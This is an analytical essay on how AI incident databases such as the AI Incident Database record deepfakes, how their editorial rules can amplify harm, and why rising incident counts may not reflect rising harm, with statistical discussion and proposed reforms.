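The three databases rely almost entirely on journalism. Allmendinger and colleagues could compare 1,901 of the incidents with the companies' financial filings, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. So when a newsroom holds back a story about an obscure clip, the clip usually stays out of the databases too. If more editors follow the advice on restraint, the number of recorded incidents could fall even while the number of fakes rises.

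Unlike most of the other databases, the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database stores the fakes themselves. Researchers need the original files to check each other's descriptions and to study how fakes change. But if anyone can open such a collection, the fakes stay available after platforms have deleted them.

### What AIID counts as an incident

AIID has published detailed rules for its editors. The second version, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) wrote as the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, dates from October 2026. It separates three kinds of record:

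- A *report* is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing.
- An *incident* is a specific event in which an AI system played a part in alleged harm or near harm. Editors attach every report about the same event to one incident, so a fake that fifty newspapers cover still counts once.
- An *issue* is a danger that has not yet led to a known event.

Editors decide whether an AI system played a part by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Cheapfakes such as the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi would not qualify, whatever damage they did, because nobody needed AI to make them.

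Synthetic media count only when somebody uses them in the world and harm or near harm follows. The guide's examples and rules lead to these results:

| Case | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A false AI-generated video of a candidate circulates and leads to an official complaint | Incident | Somebody used it in real politics, and it did harm |
| A bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer | Incident | The harm was close, and an outsider prevented it |
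| Researchers make a deceptive image in a laboratory demonstration | Issue | Nobody used it to deceive |
| A paper describes a flaw that nobody has exploited | Issue | There is a danger but no event |
| An account posts an obvious parody with an AI label | Usually no entry | Nobody shows deception or harm |
| A campaign posts misleading AI-generated memes | No incident unless specific harm follows | Being political or offensive is not enough |

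These rules keep many trivial fakes out of the totals, but editors can still find it hard to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty with disinformation campaigns, which journalists often report as one continuing story even though they contain many separate fakes. AIID has had one entry for a Russian campaign in Latin America and another for a single deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

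The new guide allows separate entries for a campaign and one of its fakes if the fake has its own date, victim or consequences. Anyone who adds up the entries will count some events twice. Editors should link these pairs as related incidents so researchers can find them.

### The guide and the five routes

Atherton and McGregor wrote the guide to make records accurate and comparable. Some of its rules also limit amplification, while others could increase it.

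The first route is reach. The guide sets no minimum audience, so the clip of Ruth Calder would have qualified with only 400 views if it had led to an official complaint. Usually a news outlet has already published the story, so AIID adds few new viewers. But editors may rely on a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence, and the entry could then be the first account of the fake outside its original platform.

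Under the guide, editors should preferably illustrate a report with a picture from the report itself. In a story about a deepfake, that picture may be the deepfake, and the guide does not require editors to label it.

AIID tries not to lend credibility to false claims. It records allegations without ruling on them, and its editors use words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" when the facts are disputed. They should not rely on a detection tool alone to establish that something is AI-generated, which protects people in genuine videos wrongly called fake.

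A cautious word such as "allegedly" can still harm the person depicted if it is misplaced. The title "Video Allegedly Shows Candidate Admitting Bribe" suggests that the bribe may be real. Since the *Courier* has the original recording, the guide would allow the title to state the alteration as fact, as in "AI-Altered Video Falsely Incriminated British Mayoral Candidate Ruth Calder". The description can mention the bribery claim.

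The guide also affects whose names turn up in searches. Editors first tag the harmed person as a member of a group, and add a name only if it makes the record materially better. An elderly woman who lost money to a scam is tagged "elderly scam victims", while a politician targeted by a political deepfake is tagged by name. The guide has no separate rule for sexual deepfakes, but editors must consult the detailed guidance before naming a child or a vulnerable person.

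Editors preserve the complete text of each report, so a name left out of the tags stays in the record if the journalist used it. Paeth and colleagues note that anyone can download the whole dataset, so a later deletion does not affect copies people already have. Editors must also add enough context for a reader who knows nothing about the case, including the place or institution where it matters. For a sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl, the name of the town could identify her.

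The guide's biggest gap is its treatment of methods. It has no rule about links to fakes, the names of tools or the wording of prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Editors file an unexploited jailbreak as an issue, which keeps it out of the incident total, but they still save the full text of the paper or article that describes it, along with its "meaningful links".

An AIID record is only as careful as its sources because it copies their articles. If a newspaper withheld the name of an app for undressing women, the copy omits it too. If the newspaper printed the name and a link and later removed them, AIID may still have both. Coordinated disclosure has a similar weakness, since editors who find a public post about an unpatched flaw are not instructed to check whether the developer knows about it.

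Editors should also add the name of the product involved when a source gives it, and AIID's index shows how many incidents involve each system. This helps regulators and buyers of driverless cars, but it also produces a directory of apps that undress people in photographs, in which the apps with the most known abuse have the highest counts.

The last way an entry can amplify deception is by rewarding the people behind it, and the guide handles this better. Under the guide, editors should not create an entry for every post or image in an influence operation, or describe an operation as state-linked unless the evidence supports it. But they don't have to state how many people it reached. A contractor such as the Social Design Agency, which collected press clippings about its work, could also show its client an AIID entry. Stating the operation's audience or its category on the Breakout Scale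 would make the entry less flattering.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Exposure is the amount of use or contact that could lead to harm, such as the number of miles driverless cars travel. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The share recorded is the fraction of those events that reach the database.

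Suppose the number of people making deepfakes doubles, and each maker causes as much harm as before. Over the same period, journalists become interested in deepfakes, and the share of harmful ones that reaches the database rises from 10% to 30%. The database would record six times as many incidents, although the harm has only doubled.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that determine what share of cases is recorded. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The published report then has to reach the database and meet its definition of an incident. If half the cases pass each of the six filters, fewer than one in sixty is recorded. A dramatic event with a vocal English-speaking victim is far more likely to be recorded than slow harm to people in a poor or remote area.

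Driverless cars are a rare case where an incident database can be compared with mandatory records. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those reports with AIID's incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. In any one month, California recorded up to 22 collisions and AIID recorded at most four incidents.

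The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 (a perfect match would be 1). When the researchers used each series to sort the months into stages such as "rapid expansion", the stages matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance. California's figures also dropped sharply after the company Cruise suspended its cars in October 2023, but AIID's did not.

The comparison is a little unfair to AIID, which also covers crashes elsewhere and Teslas with a human driver in charge. Still, a regulator could have learned almost nothing from its count about how often driverless cars were crashing in California. McGregor, who wrote the guide with Atherton, is one of the researchers, so AIID's own leadership shares this criticism.

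### Adjusting deepfake counts for attention

No authority collects mandatory reports of deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the AI Incident Database's deepfake count without them. They examined 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, covered by 1,114 reports. For incidents after 2021, the median delay before discovery was one day.

The short delay suggests that the database follows the news closely. Some incidents still arrive late, however, so the researchers raised the counts for the last four months, multiplying the most recent one by up to five. They then fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

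log(μ) = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃M + log(E)

- μ is the expected number of deepfake incidents in a month.
- α is a constant that sets the general level.
- t is time, measured from the middle of the period. Including t² as well lets growth speed up or slow down.
- M is public attention, based on how often people searched Google for "deepfake". One unit is a standard deviation, or about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale.
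- E is the availability of tools. The researchers added up the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of date.

The β terms are coefficients estimated from the data. Because log(E) has no estimated coefficient, the model assumes that doubling the availability of tools doubles the expected number of incidents. The monthly counts varied more than a simple model of random events allows, so the researchers used a negative binomial model, which permits more variation.

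The estimated coefficient for search interest, β₃, was 0.633, meaning that each additional unit of search interest was associated with 88% more recorded incidents in a month (e^0.633 ≈ 1.88), after adjusting for time and tools. But the standard error gives a 95% interval from a fall of about 15% to a fourfold rise, so the data do not clearly show that attention raised the count. The evidence that growth was speeding up was also borderline (p = 0.055).

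The researchers then calculated how far each month's count was above or below the expected number. If the model gives four incidents and the database has six, the difference on the log scale is log(6 ÷ 4), or about 0.41. They call this difference the media-adjusted excess risk. It stayed low until early 2022 and was higher on average over the next 43 months.

The most useful comparison is between two periods within the later years. Between January 2023 and January 2025, AIID recorded 6.7 deepfake incidents a month, and the adjusted measure was 0.69 standard deviations above its average. From February to September 2025, the count nearly doubled to 13.2 a month, the highest in the data, while the adjusted measure fell to 0.05, so headlines based on the two measures would report opposite trends.

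Neither story would be safe, because the adjustment itself has several weaknesses:

- *Attention may be an effect as well as a cause.* A wave of real fakes makes people search for "deepfake". In such a month the model can treat part of a genuine increase as if publicity had produced it.
- *Stars are a poor measure of use.* A news story can earn a tool thousands of stars from people who never open it, while commercial apps may have none.
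- *The adjusted measure is not the amount of harm.* The equation already allows for a smooth rise over time, so the measure shows departures from that rise. A steady and serious increase could leave it near zero.
- *Every incident counts equally.* An academic demonstration has the same weight as a fraud that costs millions.

The date of the change is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues place it in March 2022 and connect it with two popular face-swapping tools, but their appendix links one of those tools to a surge in 2023. When they halved the weight of each star every 6 or 12 months instead of every 24, the change came in February 2022. A re-run with the original 24 months put it in September 2021.

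The labels also depend on the classification scheme. Under the scheme in the main text, deepfakes since 2022 are "endemic unmitigated", meaning the harm persists and nothing has reduced it. Under the six-stage scheme used for cars, the same months are "endemic mitigated". Three forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month.

The researchers argue that a panel of experts should decide what stage a harm has reached, using the equation's figures as one input, just as public health officials used incomplete data during the pandemic. That is sensible, provided the panel publishes its reasons.

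The paper also shows how hard restraint is for researchers. Its appendix names all eight tools and notes that one was popular in fraud. Readers need the names to repeat the analysis, and programmers can easily find these well-known tools anyway. But the researchers could have published only the combined index and shared the names with anyone who wanted to check it.

### How a blog post became a study

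Early in 2026, AIID wrote in a blog post rounding up its entries for the previous three months that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues cite this episode as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully people should make them.

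The post informally summarized cases that contributors had sent in, mostly from the news. Calling it a "study" suggests that somebody had measured how common the fraud was, which is not possible from a collection of news reports. The claim may be true, but the entries could only show that many examples existed.

Such a claim can gain authority each time someone repeats it. Journalists report individual scams, and contributors send the articles to AIID. An editor summarises them as a trend in a blog post, and a newspaper reports the trend as research. Other outlets can then cite the newspaper without reading the post. AIID's rules should prevent editors from recording the newspaper's article as a new incident, because it describes no specific event. But the OECD's monitor accepts trend stories, so there the article could add to the total that the next trend story cites.

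An exaggerated claim about fraud is less dangerous than one about elections, since it may make people more careful with their money. But it can also add to the general alarm that leads people to doubt genuine recordings.

The new version of the guide, published some months later, warns researchers not to treat AIID as a complete census or present its counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure. It adds that a lack of entries does not show a lack of incidents. These warnings are for people who use the data, and the guide has no rule for how AIID should word its own announcements, one of which led to the *Guardian*'s headline.

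### Vendors' figures and fraud complaints

Companies that sell security products report much larger increases. Mengesha and colleagues quote several from a compilation by the security company StingrAI, including a fourfold increase in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024, and a 1,300% rise (to 14 times as many) in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025. They present these figures alongside other evidence on deepfake investment scams in the United States.

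| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake investment scams in AIID | 13 | 21 | 1.6 times |
| Investment fraud complaints to the FBI | About 48,000 | About 73,000 | 1.5 times |
| Losses in those complaints | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | 1.3 times |
| Complaints that mentioned AI | No figure | About 4,400 | Unknown |
| Deepfake fraud attempts at call centres (vendor's figure) | No figure | No figure | 14 times |

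The rows measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Criminals could make 14 times as many attempts and find only a few more victims. But a vendor's count also rises when it gains customers, checks more calls or improves its detector. Without the number of calls checked, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from criminals making more attempts. Vendors also have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

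In 2025, about 6% of investment fraud complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, but some victims may not have known that a face or voice was synthetic. About 85% involved a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with synthetic media, though many of those scammers may not have used any. Only about one fraud victim in twenty complains to the authorities, according to older surveys. Depending on which of these figures they use, writers could estimate that anywhere from 4,400 to more than 1.2 million Americans lost money to deepfake investment scams in 2025.

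AIID's count is no more reliable. A language model estimated that the 21 entries for 2025 covered between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. The range is so wide because an entry can describe one victim or a whole campaign. The rise from 13 entries to 21 is also small enough to be due to chance.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the trend is "unclassifiable". To say whether deepfake scams are becoming more dangerous, they would need to know whether the number of victims is growing faster than the number of attempts, and they cannot estimate either well enough. They suspect that attempts are growing faster, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams. That guess is based partly on the vendors' figures, so it deserves little weight.

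### What trackers could change

Databases that hold the fakes could separate the description from the media. Anyone could read what a clip depicts, when it appeared, how far it spread and how investigators identified it. Researchers would apply for the file itself and agree not to republish it. Platforms could use a digital fingerprint of the file to find copies, without the file being available for public download.

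When a database restricts access, somebody has to assess the applications, and a journalist on a deadline or a researcher without a university post may not get in. These drawbacks are hard to justify for a harmless fake that millions have already seen, but easier for an obscure clip that platforms have removed. A general database should not store sexual fakes at all.

The simplest improvement for AIID is a rule on links. Editors could replace a live link to a fake or a tool with a short note, such as "link to the altered video removed", and keep the untouched article in a private file. They would not need a new system, because the guide already tells them to keep the original when they have to heavily change a badly formatted source. A visible note would also comply with the ban on silently rewriting sources. The public download would need the same changes, or the links would remain there.

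Editors currently have little basis for doing this on their own initiative. They may depart from the guide when following it would make a record less accurate, less clear or less fair to the evidence, but preventing harm to the person depicted is not a listed reason.

The same rule could cover apps made for sexual abuse. Editors would tag only the general type of system and, as in a careful news story, the companies that could act against the app.

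Trackers could also show how coverage affects their counts. AIID could list the number of reports, outlets and contributors beside each yearly total. If deepfake incidents and active contributors both double, readers will know that the rise in incidents may partly reflect more reporting.

Capture-recapture, another method from epidemiology, uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose AIID had 300 deepfake incidents for some period, AIAAIC had 200, and 120 appeared in both. AIID would then contain 60% of AIAAIC's incidents. If it contained the same share of all incidents, the total would be 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500. The two lists together contain 380, so about 120 would be missing from both.

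The true number would probably be higher than the estimate, because both databases depend on the news and tend to miss the same unreported cases. Even so, including the estimate would remind readers that the published total is a minimum. Allmendinger and colleagues have already done the laborious part, which is matching incidents across the databases.

AIID could apply the same care to its announcements. For example, it could have written, "We recorded 21 deepfake investment scams in the United States in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The rise may reflect more scams, more reporting or chance." Newspapers would struggle to turn that wording into a headline about scams on an industrial scale.
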